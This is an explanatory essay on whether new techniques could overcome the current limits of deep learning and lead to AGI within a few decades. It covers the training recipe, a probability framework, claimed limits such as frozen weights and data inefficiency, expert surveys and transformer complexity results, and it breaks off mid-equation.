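# Whether new techniques could overcome the current limits of deep learning within a few decades

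## The argument and its four premises

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The leading chatbots, image generators and coding assistants of 2026 all use it. Many researchers doubt, however, that deep learning as developers now practise it can lead to AI with the full range of human mental abilities. A common reply is that so many people work on AI, and publish so fast, that somebody will probably find techniques to remove the remaining obstacles within a few decades, even though nobody can yet say what those techniques will be.

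That answer contains several claims, and a person can accept one and reject another. Knowing what the present method consists of helps in judging them.

### Deep learning and the current recipe

A deep learning system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, and connections between them that each have a number called a weight. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the layers, compares the output with the desired one and computes an error. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. If L is the error and w a weight, one step replaces w by w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, over billions or trillions of examples.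 Nobody specifies which features the network should pick out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

Developers build on this core with a fairly standard sequence of steps, the current recipe, which the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes. The first step is pretraining. Developers take a transformer, a type of network with an "attention" mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter most, and train it to predict what comes next in a vast body of human text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune the network, first on smaller, selected sets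 of examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check that the answer is right. *From AGI to ASI* reports that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

Developers freeze a network's weights when training ends, so conversations with users don't change it. Until the developer trains the model again, anything the system learns in use has to stay in the text it is processing or in notes stored outside the network.

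The rest of the recipe applies when a model is used. Models do better on hard problems when they use more computation on an answer and write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that replied at once answered "a sugar cube", while one that first wrote out its steps went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before giving the correct answer. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or an external memory, and a system that uses such tools to pursue a goal is called an agent.

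According to the same survey, earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and longer pretraining, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from extra computation when the model is used. "Scaling" once referred mainly to the earlier methods. It can now mean putting more resources into every stage, so two people who disagree about whether scaling is enough may mean different things by the word.

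### What AGI means

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The definition does not include physical skill.

Authors differ on the level of ability required. Genewein and colleagues set it at roughly that of the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, require systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also list stricter standards, including one that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They distinguish the first existence of such a system, probably inside the company that built it, from its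 wide use and its economic effects. The question of whether anyone can remove the limits of deep learning concerns only the system's first existence.

The argument depends on the standard set for AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has claimed that AGI arrived with recent models, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. By a standard that low, no obstacles remain. But someone who requires an AI to learn a new job over several months, as a new employee does, will consider the models' frozen weights an unsolved problem.

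### Two questions in one formula

Does AGI need new techniques at all? And if it does, will they come in time? Debates about the future of AI often run these together. A simple formula keeps them apart:

P(limits overcome) = P(none needed) + P(needed) × P(found in time, given needed)

The left side is the probability that, by the end of the chosen period, no limit of current AI still prevents developers from building AGI. P(none needed) is the probability that the current recipe leads to AGI without new techniques, using the chips, data, energy and money that developers will have in that period. The definition includes these resources because a method that requires more than developers have would not remove the limit.

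P(needed), which is one minus P(none needed), is the probability that AGI requires at least one technique or insight that nobody yet has. The last factor is the probability that researchers find all the missing ideas and make them work at scale before the period ends, given that at least one is missing.

The line between "none needed" and "needed" depends on what counts as a new technique. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning, which would let a system keep learning after release, as an "evolution" of the current paradigm, meaning a change that keeps the core of the recipe. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. A forecaster who regards such evolutions as routine might put continual learning under "none needed", while a stricter one would put it under "needed" and then give researchers a good chance of finding it. If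 both are consistent, they arrive at the same total.

The overall estimate will be wrong if the standard for a missing idea changes partway through the argument. Someone might count continual learning as a missing idea to show that the recipe falls short, then estimate the chance of finding it as if that required a revolution, which makes the overall estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if they treat a radical gap as routine when judging the odds of filling it.

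One survey shows why the separation matters. For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI, as TechSpot reported. This figure bears only on P(none needed), though people often quote it as evidence that AGI is far off. A respondent could give that answer and still expect someone to find the missing technique within five years. The sample also leans towards universities, with 67 percent of respondents in academia and 19 percent in companies, according to a forum post by Teun van der Weij. Respondents were also judging the methods of the time, when reinforcement learning was a smaller part of training than it is now.

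### The four premises

With the formula in place, the argument from the size of the field comes down to four premises.

1. Research effort on AI is large and growing.
2. More effort brings more unforeseen techniques.
3. The remaining limits are of a kind that new techniques can remove.
4. A few decades is long enough at that rate.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Genewein and colleagues describe unprecedented amounts of computation and funding, and unprecedented numbers of researchers. Computation matters because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and more chips let them run more experiments. The input to discovery can therefore grow even where the number of researchers does not.

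Premise 2 requires that as total research effort grows, the supply of surprising and useful techniques grows too, though perhaps more slowly. This can be true even if not every researcher is looking for something radical. A field can double its output of papers by refining existing methods, but that would do little for the argument if the missing idea lies elsewhere.

Premise 3 is needed because even a steady supply of new techniques cannot overcome a limit on what any computer can do. Better techniques might, however, remove a limit that comes from a weakness in current methods. Which of the claimed limits are of which kind is a separate question.

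Premise 4 is about whether discoveries will come fast enough to meet a deadline of "a few decades," which is vague. If it means twenty to forty years from 2026, the deadline falls between 2046 and 2066, and someone who finds the argument convincing for 2066 may well reject it for 2046.

All four premises support a single factor in the formula, P(found in time, given needed). They neither support nor assume the claim that the current recipe is enough, so the argument can appeal to people who have given up on scaling. If either of the formula's two terms shrinks, the other still contributes to the total. For example, if premise 2 were false, the chance of overcoming the limits would fall, but whatever probability one had assigned to "none needed" would remain.

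The argument does not depend on a particular technique, so critics cannot refute it by finding a flaw in one proposal, and its defenders have no technique to demonstrate. Evidence has to come indirectly, from how earlier obstacles were overcome, how discovery has responded to effort in the past, and what sort of thing still seems to be missing. Genewein and colleagues call the prediction of true paradigm shifts "near impossible", but add that this is no reason to dismiss such shifts.

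### The opposing claim

A careful opponent can argue that deep learning as developers now practise it will not reach AGI at any scale they can afford, and that at least one essential idea is missing. The opponent can add that the number of researchers and papers gives no good reason to expect that idea within a few decades. This position does not require claiming that AGI is impossible or that research will stop.

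More has been written about the first half of this claim, that the recipe is insufficient. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) is typical in contrasting people, who learn from a few examples and apply the lesson to new situations, with large language models (LLMs), the text-based systems behind chatbots, which need enormous amounts of data. It relays one explanation, that the brain is better at forming compact abstractions, while the models store many special cases, each tied to its context. According to The Decoder, the AAAI report adds weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and the memory of particular episodes. Genewein and colleagues, who work at a company that is trying to build AGI, also describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient.

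Others think that scaling is enough, and *Position* (2026), a paper that favours building agents over enlarging a single model, collects some of their statements. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2022 that scaling up data, computation and model size could produce an agent capable of a large number of tasks. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further, arguing that the chatbots of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Position* replies that each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. But its own remedy overlaps with the tools and agent software already in the current recipe, so it is weaker evidence that an idea is missing than it first appears.

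The second half of the opposing claim needs its own support, which a list of weaknesses does not provide. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* concludes that AGI is unlikely to emerge from scaling language models alone, but one can agree and still accept all four premises. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger view, that current systems lack both what AGI requires and the creativity to invent architectures that would supply it, so people would have to make the breakthroughs. If that is right, automated research cannot speed up the search, but a growing number of human researchers would still continue it. To explain why they would fail too, an opponent has to attack one of the premises, for instance by arguing that new effort may concentrate on refining current methods or that each further idea may take more work than the last.

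### Scaling maximalists and paradigm shift advocates

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into types that roughly match this dispute. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computation, current architectures and AI-assisted research to produce AGI, with only incremental improvements in method. "Paradigm shift advocates" also think AGI is plausible in the next few decades but expect it to take significant work beyond scaling. (A third type, "economic skeptics", doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, which is a separate question.) Language models did the primary drafting of the report, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. They present it as a synthesis of existing literature, and the types are best read as a convenient summary of the range of opinion, since they do not measure how many people hold each view.

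| Position | What AGI still requires | When AGI is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Scale and incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Targeted changes in architecture | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, skeptical end | A new paradigm, because deep learning meets fundamental limits | 2050s or later |

Maximalism fits the formula imperfectly. Maximalists count on AI systems to help with AI research, and if those systems found a technique that AGI required, the case would belong under "needed" and "found in time". Sarma and colleagues' example of a maximalist is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He describes a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help to produce the next generation.

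Paradigm shift advocates disagree about how radical the new work must be. The more moderate ones want better architectures, or a combination of neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. Much of that would count as evolution in Genewein and colleagues' terms, so many members of the group expect less upheaval than its name implies. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at the skeptical end, doubts how far deep learning can go at all. He fits the group's description badly, since Sarma and colleagues also write that its members agree that the path to AGI runs through deep learning.

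Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is harder still to place. Sarma and colleagues cite his proposed architecture at the nearer end and his criticism of current systems at the skeptical end. They also give his post as chief AI scientist at Meta, which is out of date. By October 2026 he was founder and chairman of AMI Labs, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, a Chinese news report. In Seoul that month he said that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, rather than from language models. He pointed out that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no fully self-driving car yet exists. In 2024 he had said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer. His criticism of current methods is among the most radical, yet his timetable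 is shorter than that of many people who think those methods need only fixes.

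## Which limits are claimed, and what kind of limit each one is

The third premise, that new techniques can remove the remaining limits, is more plausible for some limits than for others. When critics write that "AI cannot do X", "AI" may mean one trained model, every model built with current methods, deep learning as a whole, or any computer.

The most common and least serious limits are those of a particular trained model. One system fails at a task, and a similar system succeeds a few months later because it is larger, uses better data, or computes for longer. A single test result nearly always concerns a limit of this kind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reviews an example from research on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe. Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of their tests, while Shapira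 and colleagues found in the same year that performance dropped substantially when they reworded the questions. The drop shows a weakness in the models they tested. To show that later models will share it, a critic needs to identify a mechanism that causes it or show that it persists across a long series of models.

A limit of the current recipe affects every model built with it, whatever the model's size. Frozen weights are the clearest example. Removing such a limit usually requires developing the recipe further, though it may sometimes require a new architecture.

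A limit of deep learning as a whole would apply to every many-layered network trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture or data. Such a limit is hard to establish because nobody can examine every network that someone might build.

Finally, some limits hold for any computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No new technique can overcome a limit proved this way. But AGI only has to match people, so such a limit matters only if people can do what computers cannot. Nobody has shown that people can solve Turing's problem in general.

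| Limit of | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | This chatbot fails at a certain type of riddle | More training, better data, a larger model or more computation per answer |
| The current recipe | Models gain no lasting skills from use, because their weights are frozen | Usually an evolution of the recipe, sometimes a new architecture |
| Deep learning as a whole | Gradient descent needs too many examples to learn abstract rules | A way of learning other than gradient descent, alone or alongside neural networks |
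| Any computer | No program can tell of every program whether it will stop | Nothing |

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected published claims about these limits in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. The list includes the need for too much data, the lack of inborn knowledge, and trouble with causes, new combinations of known parts, abstract rules and common sense. According to a footnote, one can reject such a claim either by denying that human-level intelligence needs the ability or by denying that current methods cannot produce it. People still dispute the claims about data, causes and new combinations. Continual learning has no entry of its own, perhaps because few people in 2019 used one model as a general assistant day after day.

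### Frozen weights

A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week has usually stopped making it by the tenth, but a language model keeps making it unless someone adds a correction to the text it is given or to its notes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also did not learn from its matches against people, so an opponent who found a flaw in its play could exploit it again in the next game.

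The obvious remedy is to go on training the model while people use it. The trouble is an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Suppose it has already learned one task, on which its error is L_old, and now trains on another, on which its error is L_new. One step of gradient descent of size η changes the old error by roughly

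ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes of an error with respect to every weight. If the two lists point in broadly opposite directions, the product in brackets is negative, and a step that improves the new task makes the old one worse. Ordinary gradient descent includes nothing to prevent this.

Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old examples into the new training, or by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Both methods keep the core of the recipe, which supports the view of Genewein and colleagues that continual learning would be an evolution of it.

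People who think scale is enough can reply that AGI may not need to keep changing its weights. A system can write down that a client prefers short reports and read the note next time. This works well for facts, but it is less clear that it works for skills nobody can put into words, such as a sense of which research direction will succeed. A trial in which people and note-keeping models did the same job for several months would settle much of the dispute.

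### Learning from few examples

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by their early teens, while developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion word fragments, around a hundred thousand times as many. One reason for the gap is that gradient descent changes each weight only slightly at each step, so a pattern usually has to recur many times before a network learns it. Another is that training starts from random weights, whereas evolution has shaped a child's brain before any learning begins.

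The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests how much of this gap better technique can close. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and much of the text is the kind of speech children hear. In the first year, the winning entries used an improved transformer and outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The organisers also found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

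BabyLM is evidence against the idea that deep learning needs a fixed, enormous amount of data, since changes to the network and its training let models learn much more from the same text. It is weaker evidence that networks can learn as children do, because the tests mainly cover grammar and language understanding, and many entrants trained their models on the same text repeatedly, which is not how children hear language.

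Another reply is that pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, so a fair comparison with a child should look at how fast a model learns afterwards. As Bakshi notes, Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model with 175 billion weights could pick up tasks from a few examples in its input. But Bakshi follows the AI researcher François Chollet in caring more about how efficiently a system acquires new skills than about how many it already has. By that standard, learning from a few examples is impressive only if it extends to tasks unlike those in the training data.

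The need for data is also a smaller problem if developers can make more of it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could train on the results of their own actions in simulations and in the real world. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* warns that training on text from another language model often reaches a ceiling quickly, and recommends deriving examples from sources that a computer can check, such as programs that verify proofs. Both methods work best where a system can practise easily and find out whether it succeeded. Slow learning would matter most in settings such as a job in a small firm, where there are few past cases and no automatic check. It is unsettled whether slow learning is a limit of the recipe or of deep learning, but the BabyLM results make it more likely to be a limit of the recipe.

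### Forming new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes about AGI and its risks, has argued that language models draw on concepts that people created and show little ability to create their own. A possible explanation is that pretraining rewards a network for predicting human text. An internal representation of natural selection helps with that because biologists already use the concept in their writing. Before Darwin, the idea would have appeared in no text, so representing it would have done little to help a network predict what people wrote.

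Results from 2026 that no model could have copied from its training text make a simple version of this claim hard to defend. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time under a suitable outside force. They also mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

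But new results don't always require new concepts, since a proof may combine familiar tools in a way nobody had tried. Better evidence against Benson-Tilsen would be a definition or theory that an AI system introduced and mathematicians then adopted in their own work. His claim is also hard to classify. If reinforcement learning on hard problems eventually rewards useful concepts, the existing recipe can overcome the limit. But the limit is one of deep learning itself if forming concepts requires some other way of learning.

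### Models of the world and planning

LeCun's case for world models starts from the claim that text lacks the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share. The embodied AI chapter of the AAAI report, AAAI (2025), makes the same point. LeCun wants a system to plan, meaning that it would use its world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and choose among them.

He has also argued in lectures that producing an answer one word fragment at a time makes long answers unreliable. Suppose that each fragment has a chance e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n fragments is still correct is then

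P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error in each fragment, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments is correct about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 fragments is almost never correct.

This argument is weak because it assumes that models cannot recover from mistakes. A model that writes out its steps can notice a mistake and go back, and an agent can run its program and see that it fails. Measurements on long tasks suggest that this helps a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on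 8 May. Such tasks take far more than a thousand fragments. But they are all software tasks, so they are limited evidence about planning in messier settings.

AGI requires no physical skill, so LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers bears on it only if office work and science depend on the same understanding of the physical world as driving does. His remedy keeps neural networks and gradient descent but changes what the networks predict and how developers arrange them. The limit he describes therefore belongs to the current recipe, even though the new architecture he wants would amount to a paradigm shift. The embodied AI chapter takes the fairly optimistic view that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that act in the world as capably as people do.

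### Combination and cause

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack people's systematic ability to recombine what they know. For example, someone who knows what "jump" means and has learned to "walk twice" can immediately "jump twice". The 2019 list from AI Impacts cites Fodor and Pylyshyn, Gary Marcus, and experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which networks often failed on new combinations of familiar commands.

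Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A situation with ten features that can each take ten values has ten billion. No learner can see them all, but one that deals with each feature separately has only a hundred values to learn. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* applies similar reasoning to networks. A single undivided network tends to need more examples to generalise reliably as the task gains dimensions. If the network is made of modules that match the task's structure, the number of examples needed can stay the same, at least on controlled tests.

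The paper also claims that current language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, and attributes this to the rigorous abstractions those fields already have. The pattern could also arise because developers can check answers in these fields automatically and use the checks for reinforcement learning. If missing abstractions are the problem, models will remain shallow in fields like medicine or law until somebody supplies them, whereas if the problem is a lack of checks, a reliable way of grading answers would be enough.

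Neither explanation points to a limit of deep learning as a whole. The same paper accepts that transformers can learn to combine parts, although success depends on the training data and on how developers set the initial weights. It proposes deriving training examples from explicit structures, such as networks of linked facts, and training small language models on them, which is still deep learning. Lake and Baroni themselves reported in 2023 that a standard transformer, after training on a long series of small combination problems, generalised about as systematically as the people they tested.

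The computer scientist Judea Pearl's objection concerns causes. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring one on. In Pearl's notation,

P(storm | low reading) > P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm)

where "do" marks something that a person brings about by acting. Different arrangements of causes can produce exactly the same observed frequencies, so in general no learner, human or machine, can tell them apart by watching alone. This is a true limit of any computer, but it applies only to a computer that learns from passive observation without further assumptions.

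Language models avoid part of the limit Pearl describes, because the text they learn from contains experimental results and people's explanations of causes. Agents can also act and observe what happens. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI says embodied systems can learn, test and revise causal models, and that a body is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary. The narrower question that remains is whether models use their causal knowledge reliably in unfamiliar cases. If they don't, that is a flaw in those models or in the methods used to build them, and Pearl's mathematics does not show that it must persist.

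### The cost of further scaling

All the claims so far name an ability that models are said to lack. A critic can instead grant that scaling would work in principle and argue that nobody can afford it. When developers increase computation C, a model's error in predicting text tends to follow a power law:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

Here E is the error that no amount of computation removes, a is a constant, and α measures how quickly the remaining, reducible error shrinks as computation grows. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the reducible error, and halving that error would take about a thousand times the computation.

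*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* adds physical problems, including failures of local power grids and heavy water use. It argues that the main energy burden has moved from training models, which happens once, to running them, which continues for as long as they are used. Models that write out long chains of reasoning use orders of magnitude more computation per question.

But computation is quickly becoming cheaper and more plentiful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together, these multiply effective computation by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. On the illustrative figure above, that would halve the reducible error every three years. Even if spending stopped growing,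 they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues think it equally possible that the current approach will meet its "natural" limits by the end of the decade. Each more advanced system may also need far more computation. Nobody knows how a fall in prediction error translates into abilities. Bakshi accepts the power laws but argues that better scores don't show that a system has everything general intelligence requires.

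The view that scale alone is enough draws heavily on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. If so, many of the missing abilities may simply appear in larger systems. But Genewein and colleagues' factor of three comes from better algorithms, and they attribute it largely to many small changes. A forecast based on tenfold growth therefore already depends on a steady supply of modest new techniques.

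### How many ideas are missing

Most critics name one or two gaps, but Bakshi, a lawyer, names twenty-three requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. One is grounding, meaning that a system's symbols connect to things in the world as well as to other symbols. Bakshi argues that progress on one requirement does not carry over to the others, and concludes that no single new architecture can produce AGI.

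The number of requirements matters because researchers would have to meet all of them. If there were twenty-three independent gaps and each had a 95 percent chance of being closed in time, the chance of closing all of them would be 0.95²³, or about 31 percent. With two gaps it would be about 90 percent. The gaps are unlikely to be independent, since one advance in learning might close several. Bakshi also expects some of his requirements to prove redundant or to be met by architectures already under development. He has to infer what every generally intelligent system needs from one example, humans, so the true number of requirements is uncertain.

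### What the experts were asked

People often cite surveys to settle which of these claims are right. They cite the AAAI figure of 76 percent most often, and journalists have worded it in different ways. According to the summary of the answers, respondents judged "scaling up current AI approaches". TechSpot described this as adding computing power and data to current models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presented the question as whether neural networks alone will be enough. That last wording would make the figure a judgment of deep learning as a whole, but a new kind of neural network would not count as scaling up current approaches.

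Respondents, about a fifth of whom were students, also chose which topics to answer. According to AAAI, slightly over 55 percent of the 475 answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI. A percentage from one chapter therefore describes only the people who answered its questions. The Decoder, for example, reported that 60 percent of respondents think at least half the methods for human-like thinking must be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and symbols. AAAI's figure is 61.8 percent of those who answered on reasoning, or about 160 people, a third of the sample. Most of them said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so enthusiasts for symbolic methods may have been overrepresented. The same caution applies to the 76 percent.

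Other surveys ask researchers when they expect AI to reach a given level. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

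AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than AGI. The experts it surveyed gave even odds that AI would meet that standard by 2042, but they gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The 56-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the question's wording, and anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' view should also quote 2098.

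In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a more careful question. It concerned a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though medians from separate answers need not combine exactly.

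The biases in these samples may pull in opposite directions. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports a concern that AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the sample was drawn. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more skeptical of explosive progress than staff at those companies.

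Medians also don't show how widely experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

### Do many experts expect new techniques within decades?

Most experts surveyed doubt that current approaches will scale to AGI, yet the experts' median dates for AGI fall within a few decades. Together, these results seem to support the inference that many experts expect new techniques to arrive in that time.

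The 76 percent who doubted scaling and the 2042 date for AGI can't be combined to show how many people hold both views. The figures come from different people, who answered at different times under different definitions. A 50 percent chance of AGI by 2042 also doesn't mean that half of the respondents expect it by then. If one group had answered both questions, with 76 percent doubting scaling and 50 percent expecting AGI by 2042, at least 26 percent would have held both views.

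The reasoning works better for a single person. Someone who gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2042, and a 20 percent chance that the current recipe suffices, must attribute at least 30 of those 50 percentage points to new techniques. In the formula from the previous section, 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.8 × P(found in time, given needed), so the probability of finding the techniques in time, if they are needed, is 0.375. If the person uses "unlikely" to mean 40 percent rather than 20, only 10 points have to come from new techniques, and that probability falls to about 0.17.

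One small poll asked the same people both when AGI would arrive and whether it required a fundamental breakthrough. In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. A fundamental breakthrough was required according to 52.4 percent, while 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be.

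Of the 103 researchers polled, 68 thought AGI was here or at most five years away, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Some of those 19 may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough. The rest expect a fundamental discovery within five years, much sooner than the argument from the size of the field requires. The poll doesn't show how representative these researchers are, but it makes it likely that a sizeable minority holds the inferred combination of views.

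How much weight that view deserves depends on why they hold it. Some may know of promising work on a particular gap, such as continual learning, in which case their forecasts add evidence beyond the size of the field. Others may reason only that a large and fast-growing field is bound to find something, and treating their forecasts as further evidence for that argument would count the same reason twice.

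## What became of limits claimed earlier

Some claims about what deep learning cannot do are now old enough to check. If new techniques removed many of those limits, premise 3 is more plausible for the limits that remain. Few critics stated their claims precisely enough to test, but one limit came with a mathematical proof.

### A proved limit on transformers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes every word of the input at the same time. This makes training fast because modern chips do many calculations in parallel. But a model that must answer immediately can do only as many sequential steps as it has layers, however long the question is.

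Suppose a ball lies under the second of five cups, and somebody swaps cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 4, then to 1, stays there for the third swap, and ends at 3. Whether a swap moves the ball depends on every swap before it. A network can save time by combining neighbouring pairs of swaps, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds for n swaps. The number of rounds still grows with n, so with a fixed number of layers this shortcut also fails once the list is long enough.

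*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that any transformer that answers at once and calculates with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input length, using a number of components that grows no faster than some power of that length. Tracking the ball is outside TC⁰ unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice. More training data would not help, because the proof covers even the best possible weights.

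A transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that such steps extend what a transformer can compute. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it needs only the last position and the next swap to work out the next position, which a few layers can do.

How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. For an input of length n, writing a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in, as the cup game requires. If the steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows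 as a power of n. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Both results are easy to overstate. The original bound applies to inputs of unlimited length. If each layer could do one round of pairing, twenty layers could in principle handle about a million swaps. The later proof assumes an idealised form of attention, and shows that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps probably takes too much computation to be practical.

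Still, the case shows how a technique can get around a proven limit. The theorem remains true, but it applies only to models that answer immediately, and developers stopped requiring that. They didn't need a new architecture, and one might not have helped. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any network built for massive parallel training will probably face similar restrictions. Researchers tried "scratchpads" for intermediate steps in 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, before theory explained why they help.

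### How reasoning models learned to use the extra steps

A model that can write intermediate steps may still write useless ones. Pretraining teaches it to imitate the worked solutions that people publish, which often leave out false starts and corrections. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought that lead to correct answers.

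In this training the model makes several attempts at a problem, a checking program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the developer compares each reward with the average, b. In a simple version, an attempt y changes the weights w by

Δw = η (r − b) ∇ log p(y)

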